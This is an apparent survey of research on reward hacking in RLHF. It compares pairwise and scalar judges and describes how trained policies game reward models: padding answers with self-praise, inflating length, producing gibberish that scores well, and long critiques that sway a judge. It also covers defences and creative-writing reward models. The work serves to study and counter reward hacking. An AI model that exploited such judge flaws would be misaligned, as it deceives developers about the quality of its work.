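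Even with a prompted judge, developers need some human labels to check its verdicts. With 400 labelled pairs, they can measure an agreement rate of around 75% to within about four percentage points. At $0.67 per label, the labels cost less than $300.

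## Which rewards are easier to game

Every reward in RLHF is an imperfect substitute for what people want. Early in training, a higher reward usually means better work. With enough training, the reward can keep rising while true quality peaks and then falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. The usual cause is reward hacking, where the policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the judge.

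### How overoptimisation develops

People can't grade enough outputs to trace this curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and policies trained on the smaller models' scores. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and a simple formula fitted the curve:

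gold gain = d · (α − β · log d), where d = √KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. The constant α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how fast it erodes. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL is about 20 and returns to zero when the KL reaches 148. Under the formula, the gain returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL of the peak for any α and β.

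Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing drift from the reference policy had the same effect as stopping training early, since it did not raise the gold score for the same amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

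They found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit in 2026 that gives one. The limit stops rising at a KL of log(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to the prompt. With 100,000 comparisons, that KL is 12.2 if every response is relevant and 7.6 if only 1% are. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only 2.3.

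The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula also describes DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Prompted judges can be gamed too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems while a smaller, fixed Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. They used the known answers only to measure progress. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even though each reward was an average of eight verdicts.

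Random errors alone wouldn't produce this decline. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality then rises steadily with the score:

true gain = gain in score · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If true quality and the reward's error have equal variance, half of every extra point of reward reflects a real improvement in quality. This kind of noise wastes effort but never makes the policy worse. A decline in quality points to other errors, such as occasional extreme overestimates or a feature that the judge always overrates. Pairwise judgement could help with one of these errors but not the other.

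### Writing-Zero

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) claims that a pairwise reward is harder to game than a scalar one. The team at Alibaba trained policies for creative writing, mostly in Chinese, with each kind of reward.

The scalar reward model was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, including 30,000 about writing. The team used its scores to select about 10,000 writing pairs in which the chosen text scored well and clearly above the rejected one, and trained the pairwise judge on those. The judge, a generative reward model with 32 billion parameters, reads two texts, writes criteria suited to the prompt, critiques both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. It was first trained to imitate verdicts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that matched the recorded choice whichever text came first. It was then trained with GRPO, with a reward of +1 when the chosen text got the higher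 score and −1 when it got the lower one, and a smaller reward for gaps of less than two points.

During policy training, the method picks one rollout from each group at random as a temporary reference, and the judge compares the group with it. A rollout that wins gets +1 and one that doesn't gets −1. The method uses these rewards directly as the advantages, without subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation as GRPO does. A rollout that would beat three quarters of the others gets +0.5 on average over the possible references, but its reward in any one step depends on which reference is picked. An unusually strong or weak reference would give nearly every rollout the same reward, so the method discards groups with very lopsided results. It keeps a group of 16 only if between 4 and 12 rollouts win.

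The team started training from both an untuned base model and a model already fine-tuned on examples. The last column of the table gives scores on 211 of Alibaba's own writing requests. A separate reward model, trained on people's judgements of earlier responses to those requests, produced these scores.

| Starting model | Reward | WritingBench | Alibaba's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
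| Base | Scalar | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base | Pairwise | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned | Scalar | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned | Pairwise | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Training the base model on the scalar reward made its responses largely unreadable, yet its WritingBench score was the highest of the six. The separate reward model, which is also scalar, scored it a full point below the pairwise-trained policy. A scalar model can therefore detect at least some hacked text if the policy hasn't trained against that model.

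The scalar-trained policy also padded its texts with explanations of how well they met the request. On average, this padding took up 417 of a total length of 1,872, or 22%. For the pairwise-trained policy it took up 58 of 1,292, or 4%, compared with 10% for the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning.

People judged only the policies that started from the fine-tuned model. Across 166 prompts, they preferred the pairwise-trained policy 28 times and the scalar-trained one 18 times, with 120 ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that either is better. People clearly preferred the pairwise-trained policy to the fine-tuned model it started from, by 47 to 13 with 106 ties.

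The experiment can't show that comparison caused the difference, because the two setups also differed in other ways. The pairwise judge wrote out its reasoning, was trained on selected writing pairs instead of a general collection 20 times as large, and supplied its reward through a different algorithm. Its rewards were limited to +1 and −1. The scalar model could have provided the same kind of reward, with +1 for any rollout that scored above the randomly chosen one, but Jia and colleagues didn't report trying this. The starting point also mattered. When scalar training started from the fine-tuned model, it raised the score on Alibaba's requests from 3.31 to 3.69, and the team reports no collapse.

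*ReinDriveGen* (2026) trained a video generator of unusual driving scenes, such as a car rolling over, once with pairwise win rates and once with pointwise scores, changing only the reward. The pointwise reward sometimes produced the visual artefacts of reward hacking, while the pairwise one gave vehicles more accurate shapes and more plausible lighting. However, the comparison covered only five scenarios and was based on looking at example frames. Xu and colleagues inferred from benchmark scores that there was less hacking with Pairwise-RL, but didn't measure it directly.

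### How a less accurate judge can train a better policy

The pairwise judge in *Writing-Zero* was less accurate than the scalar reward model, picking the preferred text 57.5% of the time versus 64.7% on a test of creative and cultural writing.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training also depends on reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards for the policy's own likely outputs are spread. If a reward model gives all of these outputs nearly the same score, the policy can learn little from it, even if it ranks them perfectly. The paper proves that the minimum time needed for a given improvement is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that minimum.

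One experiment trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model in place of human judgement. One reward ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of only 0.11. Five others ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's outputs correctly, but their variances were between 0.31 and 0.63. The perfectly accurate reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. Across all the rewards, the improvement in true quality after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

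The rewards in *Writing-Zero* have high variance by design. A group with eight wins and eight losses has a variance of 1, the maximum for rewards between −1 and 1, and the method discards groups with a variance below 0.75. But the scalar-trained policies used GRPO, which rescales every group's rewards to the same spread, so low variance probably explains little of their disadvantage. Variance also mainly affects how fast the policy learns. Razin and colleagues found that, in longer runs, true quality levels off sooner under an imperfect reward and may then fall. On that evidence, the less accurate judge should eventually have been easier to game.

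The kinds of error the judges made are a more likely explanation. Suppose one judge is wrong about 42% of pairs, but no feature of the texts predicts its errors. Another is wrong about 35%, mostly because it overrates texts that contain self-praise. Over thousands of rollouts, the first judge's errors largely cancel out, and better writing still gets a higher reward on average. The second judge's errors consistently favour self-praise, so the policy can raise its reward by adding self-praise to every answer. The second judge would be more accurate but much easier to game. The padding in the scalar-trained policy's texts fits this explanation, but the explanation remains a conjecture because Jia and colleagues measured how much the policies padded their texts, not how much each judge rewarded padding.

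### Where comparison makes gaming easier

Judges can also be more easily distracted when they read two texts together. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open models as judges, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They took the answer that a judge had rejected and had another model rewrite it to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. Then the judge evaluated the pair again:

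| Change to the rejected answer | Pairwise verdicts that flipped | Pointwise verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were no more resistant on average. The Llama judge with 70 billion parameters flipped 38% of its pairwise verdicts, and the one with 3 billion flipped 33%.

A flip isn't necessarily a mistake, because the first verdict may have been wrong and a confident tone may improve an answer. A second test avoided this ambiguity by using 400 prompts with formatting instructions that a program can check. The judges had to consider only whether an answer followed them. When both answers followed every instruction, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues also gave an assertive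 tone to answers that broke at least one of the three instructions. Pairwise judges then chose the correct answer much less often, especially when the other answer broke only one or two instructions, while pointwise judges stayed about as accurate.

The result fits the finding in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* that speech judges favoured altered clips more strongly in direct comparison. But Tripathi and colleagues didn't train a policy on either kind of verdict, and they left testing judges that reason before answering for future work. If a judge's scores are so coarse that most of a policy's rollouts get the same one during training, irrelevant details can't affect the reward, but small improvements can't either.

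*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, describes a similar weakness in a full training run, where a generative judge preferred longer outputs to better, more concise ones. The judge was used for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It compared each rollout with a stored reference answer and returned −1 if the rollout was worse, 0 if it was similar and 1 if it was better. The bias appeared even though MiniMax had chosen the references through a tournament and checked that labels for the judge stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

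MiniMax tried to fix its judge's length bias before policy training by varying the lengths in the judge's training data, adding examples designed to expose weaknesses and changing the judge's architecture. These measures often failed to stop the bias once reinforcement learning began. Length could therefore still be used to game a reward that had only three possible values and was measured against a fixed reference. Answers with no content have also won comparisons against fixed references.

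Length is a problem for every kind of reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), scalar reward models learn a bias toward length from human choices, because longer responses are over-represented among the ones people chose. The same paper describes responses growing longer when rubrics supply the reward. In one set of rubrics, criteria that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses satisfied more of them.

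### Defences open to both methods

A developer can limit extreme rewards without a pairwise judge. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) turns a scalar reward model's scores into win probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula and averages them over M references:

reward = (1/M) · Σ σ(r(y) − r(reference))

The reward can't exceed 1, so an absurdly high score earns little more than a good one. Suppose four rollouts score 10, 3, 2 and 1 points above a single reference, and the first owes its score to a flaw in the reward model. GRPO would give them these advantages:

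| Score above the reference | Advantage from the raw score | Shaped reward | Advantage from the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 3 | −0.28 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.57 | 0.88 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.73 | −1.57 |

Training on raw scores reinforces only the flawed output and discourages the best honest one, while training on shaped rewards reinforces both. Shaped rewards still rank the flawed output first, so they slow how quickly training exploits a flaw but don't correct it.

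Shaping doesn't stop length growth either. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two policies on a scalar reward model's scores, shaped in this way with one reference. With ordinary GRPO, the answers became two to three times as long. Their remedy, GR³, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer relative to its group:

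new reward = reward / (1 + α · length / average length)

With α at 0.33, the value they used, a reward of 0.80 falls to 0.60 for a response of average length and to 0.48 for one twice as long.

| Policy | Training | Arena Hard | Tokens per answer | AlpacaEval | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
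| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

The extra length brought no benefit in these tests. Ordinary GRPO even lowered the smaller policy's AlpacaEval score by six points while raising its Arena Hard score by 19, so a developer who looked only at Arena Hard would have missed the drop.

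GR³ can also penalize the better of two responses because it is longer. For example, if one rollout has a reward of 0.80 and 1,200 tokens and another has 0.78 and 800 tokens, their rescaled rewards are 0.57 and 0.62, and GRPO discourages the better one. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applied GR³ to stored rollouts and counted how often it changed the sign of an advantage. This happened to 5% of responses with a learned reward model, 12% with an LLM judge that gave overall grades and 19% with a judge that used rubrics.

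Their own method first computes advantages from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to the shorter responses among those with a positive advantage, and the bonus is larger when these responses are close in quality. A good response is therefore never discouraged for being long. In tests with two policies, the method made answers about 30% shorter than training on quality alone did, and kept 98% to 102% of the improvement in quality. GR³ and the length control that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano kept 68% to 76% at similar lengths. On the smaller policy, the method kept at least 99% of the improvement with all three kinds of reward. All three scored each response on its own, but the method needs only one number per response, so it should work with win rates too.

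Controlling length may just lead the policy to game other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated features, correcting one leads the policy to exploit the others. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Retraining the judge during policy training is a broader defence, because it can address whatever flaw the policy is exploiting. MiniMax recalibrated the judge as soon as monitoring showed outputs growing longer without any gain in task success. Discriminators also need retraining, as Ye and colleagues found when they froze theirs. Retraining a scalar reward model requires new comparisons of the policy's latest outputs, which cost money if people make them. A prompted judge may need only new instructions, but someone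 has to notice the flaw first.

Kenton and colleagues kept the same judge but added a critic. The policy writes a solution, then acts as a critic and argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge reads both before deciding. The critic receives whatever share of the reward the solution does not. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and then held up. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But the critic can also game the judge. Without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and won on almost every prompt, so the team limited them to 150 words or fewer.

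### Which kinds of gaming comparison reduces

Pairwise judgement limits gaming that depends on extreme scores. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't cap the score a scalar model can give to text unlike its training data, whereas a pairwise win counts the same whatever the margin. This would explain why only the scalar reward led to gibberish in *Writing-Zero*. But the protection comes from limiting the reward, and shaping limits a scalar model's reward in the same way. Comparing a plain answer with a padded one might also help a judge see that the padding adds nothing, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

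A policy trained on pairwise comparisons can still exploit any feature that the judge consistently overrates, such as length or a confident tone. The incentive to do so depends on the opponent. Suppose each doubling of an answer's length adds one point to its score, and the answers are otherwise equal. A policy whose answers are already eight times as long as a fixed reference wins 95% of the time, and doubling their length again raises this only to 98%. When rollouts of equal length are compared with each other instead, doubling the length of one raises its win rate from 50% to 73%, however long they all are already. GRPO reduces the difference between the two cases by dividing by the spread of rewards within a group, but further padding becomes less rewarding as answers grow only when the reference is fixed.

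Policies trained on comparisons between their own rollouts especially need length control, such as the rules that Ou and colleagues built into *SERL*.

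## Creative writing and other matters of taste

Many of the tests so far used tasks where someone could check at least part of the answer. Two competent stories written for the same prompt offer nothing to check, and readers often disagree about which is better. A story prompt also has many good answers with little in common. Fluent, tidy prose is much easier to recognise than an original idea, so a judge can learn to reward polish and still look accurate on most tests.

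Disagreement limits how accurate any judge can be. Let q be the share of readers who prefer the more popular of two stories. A judge that always picks the popular one agrees with a randomly chosen reader with probability q, and no judge can do better. Two random readers agree with each other with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If readers split 70 to 30 on a comparison, two of them agree only 58% of the time, and a perfect judge matches an individual reader 70% of the time. When Shah and colleagues had online workers compare advertising taglines, two workers disagreed 44% of the time. If the workers split in the same proportion on every pair of taglines, that split was about 67 to 33, so an accuracy of 65% against individual workers would be close to the best possible.

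Researchers who build tests usually raise this limit by dropping the pairs their annotators disagree on. The scores then measure how well a judge does on the pairs where annotators agree most.

### How well judges predict readers' choices

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench to isolate taste as far as possible. Twenty language models answered prompts in 51 categories, from poetry and fantasy to slogans and internet humour. The researchers screened out the roughly 15% of answers with serious errors or breaches of the prompt. Annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means original enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths weren't far apart. This left 1,200 English pairs and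 600 Chinese ones.

Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and 14 prompted LLM judges averaged 53.9%, both barely better than guessing. The prompted judges read the two texts side by side, so pairwise judgement alone didn't help much. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% for generative reward models, but that figure is one model's score on the English pairs:

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
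| Four scalar reward models | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% |
| Fourteen prompted judges | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-Qwen-7B version | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-Qwen-14B version | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5-7B version | 81.8% | 73.3% |

All three generative models belong to the RM-R1 series. They averaged 64.6% across both languages, which reduces the lead over the scalar models from 29 points to 12. The best scalar model matched the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 on English. Ying and colleagues attribute the high score to written reasoning, but the two weaker RM-R1 models also reason in writing, and prompted judges designed for reasoning did no better than other prompted judges. The scalar group also included a model built to grade mathematics, whose English results are identical to another model's in seven of eight genres, probably because of a copying error.

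The best model's English accuracy ranged from 65.5% on role play to 92.0% on poetry, and its Chinese accuracy from 56.1% on promotional writing to 86.4% on fiction. Ying and colleagues stress such variation. Their widest range, from 18.2% to 81.8%, is for Chinese poetry, but nearly all the scores in that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that it has only 11 pairs and that the range is from two correct answers to nine.

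Some judges may have a consistent taste that differs from the annotators'. OpenAI's o3 picked the preferred text in only 42.0% of the Chinese pairs, and random guessing would almost never score that low on 600 pairs. Position bias could have the same effect if the preferred text usually appeared in the same position. In English scriptwriting, 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%, although that genre seems to have only 23 pairs.

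### Training on the domain or changing the form

None of the reward models in that test had been trained specifically on stories. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained some that were, using votes from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a shared prompt. They paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as the winner, but only if it was posted later, since older stories had more time to collect votes. They then removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

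A Bradley–Terry model reached 78% accuracy, as did a generative model that read both stories. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. When the generative model wrote out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell to 72%, the opposite of what Ying and colleagues would predict. But it had learned to reason by imitating GPT-4.1's explanations, which may be a poor way to learn.

Careful selection mattered more than the amount of data. A 1-billion-parameter scalar model levelled off at about 65% when trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without controlling for posting time. When trained on 1.03 million pairs chosen by controlling for posting time but not length, it reached 70% and learned to favour the longer story.

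*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that training on stories had a larger effect. In its test, StoryRMB, the judge picks the best of four stories for each of 1,133 prompts, so guessing scores 25%. General scalar reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and GPT-4o, the best prompted judge, scored 66.3%. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters reached 75.0% after training on about 100,000 pairs of stories, but a different starting model trained on the same data reached only 61.4%.

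Those labels depend heavily on language models. Four of them voted on most of the test's stories before people checked the result, and people ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. In the training data, about 6,000 pairs reflect readers' choices. Xia and colleagues labelled another 30,000 by assuming that a human story is better than a machine's rewrite of it, and 10,000 by assuming that a machine writes a better continuation when it can see the human one. They checked each assumption on just 20 examples. A language model labelled most of the remaining pairs.

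Two other teams trained generative judges for creative writing. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, trained a judge that first receives a list of criteria written for the prompt and then names the better text. Trained on LitBench and a set of Chinese greetings, the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 68.8% to 80.7% on the LitBench test. Even a version with 0.6 billion parameters rose from 47.7% to 72.8%, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, tested their judge on 500 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters:

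| Test | Best prompted judge | Scalar model trained on stories | Generative model trained on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 73% | 78% | 78–81% |
| StoryRMB (guessing scores 25%) | 66% | 75% | – |
| Screenwriters' choices | 62% | 54% | 68% |

On LitBench, training on stories improved the 8-billion-parameter judge by 12 points, while the best generative judge scored only about three points higher than the best scalar one. That gap may come from the generative judge's newer starting model.

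The screenwriters' test is the exception. The generative judge beat a scalar model built on the same 32-billion-parameter base by 14 points. The small number of labels may explain the gap. Li and colleagues had just over 4,000 pairs from screenwriters, a tenth of LitBench's training set, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A generative judge can rely more on what the language model has already learned about stories. This judge also had extra training, in which it first imitated 1,400 explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept only where Gemini agreed with the screenwriters whichever story came first. However, Li and colleagues' appendix describes the preference data for both reward models as machine-labelled, so it is unclear how much the scalar model learned from the screenwriters.

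### Training policies to write

In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued for a scalar reward in creative writing. The Tencent team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 200,000 human choices between texts. A prompted language model separately checked each text against the prompt's explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a required opening sentence.

Adding a fixed penalty for a broken constraint may not be enough, because a very well-written text can still end up above the group's average. RLMR therefore calculates a penalty for each group that leaves every violating text at least γ below the average:

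penalty = (n · r_max + n · γ − total reward) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of rollouts, k is the number that break a constraint, and r_max is the highest reward among those k. Suppose three slogans score 8, 7 and 4, and only the first is too long. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The long slogan's reward falls from 8 to 4, the average becomes 5, and only the slogan that scored 7 has a positive advantage. The method leaves out groups in which every rollout breaks a constraint.

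The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter policy. WriteEval is the share of the policy's answers that Claude 4 Opus preferred to the answer that human experts had chosen as the best from six strong models. ComplexBench and IFEval test whether a policy follows instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench (of 10) | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
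| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training on writing quality alone produced the highest reward model scores, but answers grew to over 1,400 tokens on average and followed instructions less well. So a reward model trained on 200,000 human choices was still easy to game, and the constraint check limited the damage.

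People also compared answers to 200 of the prompts. The RLMR policy beat the policy trained on writing quality alone 45.5% of the time and the policy trained on the average 33.5% of the time. The rest were ties and losses. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, which is exactly 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. That calculation would be fair only if RLMR had never lost. Liao and colleagues didn't test a pairwise reward.

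Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward and had people judge the results. Their policy, a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on a large collection of stories, wrote continuations from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far. As in *Writing-Zero*, the judge compared the rollouts in each group with one picked from it at random. The annotators then compared this policy with one trained with GRPO on the scalar model's scores, using 300 new prompts. They preferred the pairwise-trained policy in 66.8% of comparisons and the other in 20.9%. The pairwise-trained policy also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 59.1% to 25.4%.

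The policies in the first comparison also differed in how training weighted the rewards. When both used the same weighting, the policy trained with the generative judge still won 62.7% of the time. This is the strongest evidence from human readers that a pairwise reward can produce better stories. But the scalar model agreed with screenwriters only 54.1% of the time, so its scores may have contained little information about their taste, and a scalar model as accurate as LitBench's would have been much harder to beat.

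The other comparisons are less conclusive. In *Writing-Zero*, human readers slightly preferred the pairwise-trained policy, but the difference could be due to chance. *ArenaRL* and *Writing-RL* reported clear gains on writing from comparison, but language models scored the benchmarks.

Wei and colleagues also rely on automatic scoring. Their policy writes six texts per prompt, and the judge compares each with another chosen at random. The winner gets +2 and the loser −2. Long pieces must begin with a plan and short ones must not, and a text that breaks this rule loses 5 points. A winning poem that starts with a plan therefore gets −3, less than a losing poem without one, so the rule outweighs the judge's verdict. Long pieces that are too short and short ones that are too long also lose up to 5 points.

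After training, the 8-billion-parameter policy's WritingBench score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, and its share of excellent greetings rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. These gains could have come from the comparisons, the planning rule or the length rule, and no version of the policy was trained on scalar scores instead.

### Variety

A policy can write excellent stories that are all alike. These accuracy figures and win rates would not show this, because they come from judgements of one text or one pair at a time.

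Suppose a reference policy writes five kinds of poem about the sea equally often, and 55% of readers prefer shipwreck poems to each of the other four kinds. A Bradley–Terry model scores shipwreck poems log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, above the rest. If training penalizes drift from the reference policy with weight β, the best policy writes shipwreck poems 65% of the time at β = 0.1 and 93% of the time at β = 0.05. Without the penalty, it writes only shipwreck poems, although 45% of readers would rather have one of the other kinds.

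Pairwise judgement doesn't prevent this. A shipwreck poem wins 55% of the time against a fixed poem of another kind, while other poems win 50%. If rollouts are compared with one another, shipwreck poems keep a five-point lead in win rate however common they become. The Nash solution also gives a shipwreck poem every time, because a majority prefers it to each alternative.

Real preferences contain patterns that could narrow a policy in this way. A simple model that Fein and colleagues trained on 32 features of the LitBench stories predicted 61.2% of readers' choices. Readers tended to prefer stories with detailed inner thoughts and stories with ironic or darkly funny dialogue. They tended to vote against stories told throughout in the first person and stories with long descriptions of an invented world. Each is a mild tendency across many readers, but a policy trained on these choices could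 raise its reward by following all of them in every story.

Wei and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy fell throughout training in all three sizes of policy, and fell most in the two larger ones. The researchers interpret this as the policy settling on text that meets the judge's criteria. The policy's texts may also have become more alike, which would matter because the paper's stated aim was to avoid uniform, safe writing. But entropy can also fall because a policy makes fewer mistakes, so the drop is only a warning sign of uniformity.

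The effect of a single reference depends on how the judge uses it. A reward for closeness to the reference penalizes good texts that differ from it, but a judge that only picks the better text can reward them. But the prompt that worked best for Shi and colleagues included an instruction to mark down material that went beyond the reference. That instruction helps with factual questions but would penalize invention in fiction.

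To preserve variety, a reward has to depend on what else the policy writes, as it does when it comes from a discriminator that keeps learning. Another approach is to give unusual examples more influence. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung et al., 2025) trained policies on stored preferences and gave more weight to good stories that differed from others for the same prompt. This made the policies' stories more varied with little loss of quality.

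### Whose taste

The labels in these tests come from different kinds of readers. Four annotators scored the English texts in WritingPreferenceBench, and seven scored the Chinese ones. LitBench reflects the taste of Reddit users who vote on short stories, and *Rewarding Creativity* reflects the taste of professional screenwriters.

A model that has learned one group's taste may be of little use for predicting another's. Fein and colleagues tested their best LitBench model on five sets of writing comparisons from other researchers, several of them based on experts' edits or judgements. It scored 66.8% on one and between 47.2% and 53.8% on the other four, where guessing scores 50%. In the reverse test, WQRM, a reward model trained on experts' edits, picked the best of four stories in StoryRMB 24.0% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The kind of text also changed in both tests, since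 LitBench consists of human stories and the expert sets contain mostly machine-written ones, so differences in taste aren't the only possible explanation.

Fein and colleagues also tested their scalar model against the preferences of ordinary readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 online workers compared the model's highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt. The workers preferred the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The model was 78% accurate on pairs of Reddit stories, and the best and worst of 64 should be easier to tell apart than a typical Reddit pair. Either the workers often disagreed with one another, or much of what the model had learned didn't apply to machine-written stories.

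Experts might give more consistent labels. Fein and colleagues cite 1982 research by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which expert readers largely agreed when ranking prose and poetry. But Li and colleagues cite more recent studies that found low agreement in human evaluations of creative writing. Consistent labels also don't settle whom a chatbot should please, since a policy that pleases screenwriters may disappoint people who want a quick joke for a birthday card.

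General reward models may learn preferences that match neither group's. Xia and colleagues found that the existing models they tested were much worse at picking the best story when a person had written it and machines had written the alternatives. Training a policy on such a reward would move it further from human writing. Xia and colleagues' own model did better on these sets, as one would expect given how often human stories win in its training data.

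There is little evidence on how culture affects judges' performance. The best judge in WritingPreferenceBench scored 8.5 points lower on Chinese than on English, but other judges did better on Chinese, and Ying and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The Chinese and English halves of the benchmark used different prompts and annotators, and the quality gap within a typical pair was larger in Chinese, so comparing scores between them can't separate the effect of culture from that of difficulty.

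A developer can avoid choosing one group by learning a reward for each reader. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* amounts to

reward for a reader = w₁ · r₁(y) + w₂ · r₂(y) + …

where all readers share the basic rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and each has their own weights. If r₁ is high for ornate prose and r₂ for humour, a reader with weights of 1 and 0 gets a different ranking from one with weights of 0 and 1. A prompted judge could instead read a few of the person's past choices before comparing two texts. Both approaches let a policy write differently for different people, which a single average reward cannot do.

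### Role play, images and research proposals

In role play, a chatbot speaks as a character and has to be engaging as well as consistent. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, fitted an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model to trained annotators' rankings of five replies at each turn of a conversation. The model agreed with annotators on 88.3% of test pairs, compared with 70.6% for the best general reward model and 69.1% for GPT-4o. An earlier reward model built for role play reached only 61.1%, so training on role play doesn't guarantee high agreement with annotators.

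The choice of training pairs mattered too. Training did not converge when each reply was paired only with the next one in the ranking. It worked with all the pairs, or with only those that included the best or worst reply. Removing rankings that annotators were unsure about improved training further.

The test leaves out much of what makes role play a matter of taste. It includes only pairs in which the preferred reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other, which excludes pairs in which one reply is livelier and the other truer to the character. General models differed most from one another on attractiveness, the quality on which Ding and colleagues say annotators also disagreed.

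For images, Pref-GRPO uses each image's win rate in pairwise comparisons within its group as the reward. It gives the same reason as Zhang and colleagues do for text, which is that GRPO magnifies tiny differences between pointwise scores.

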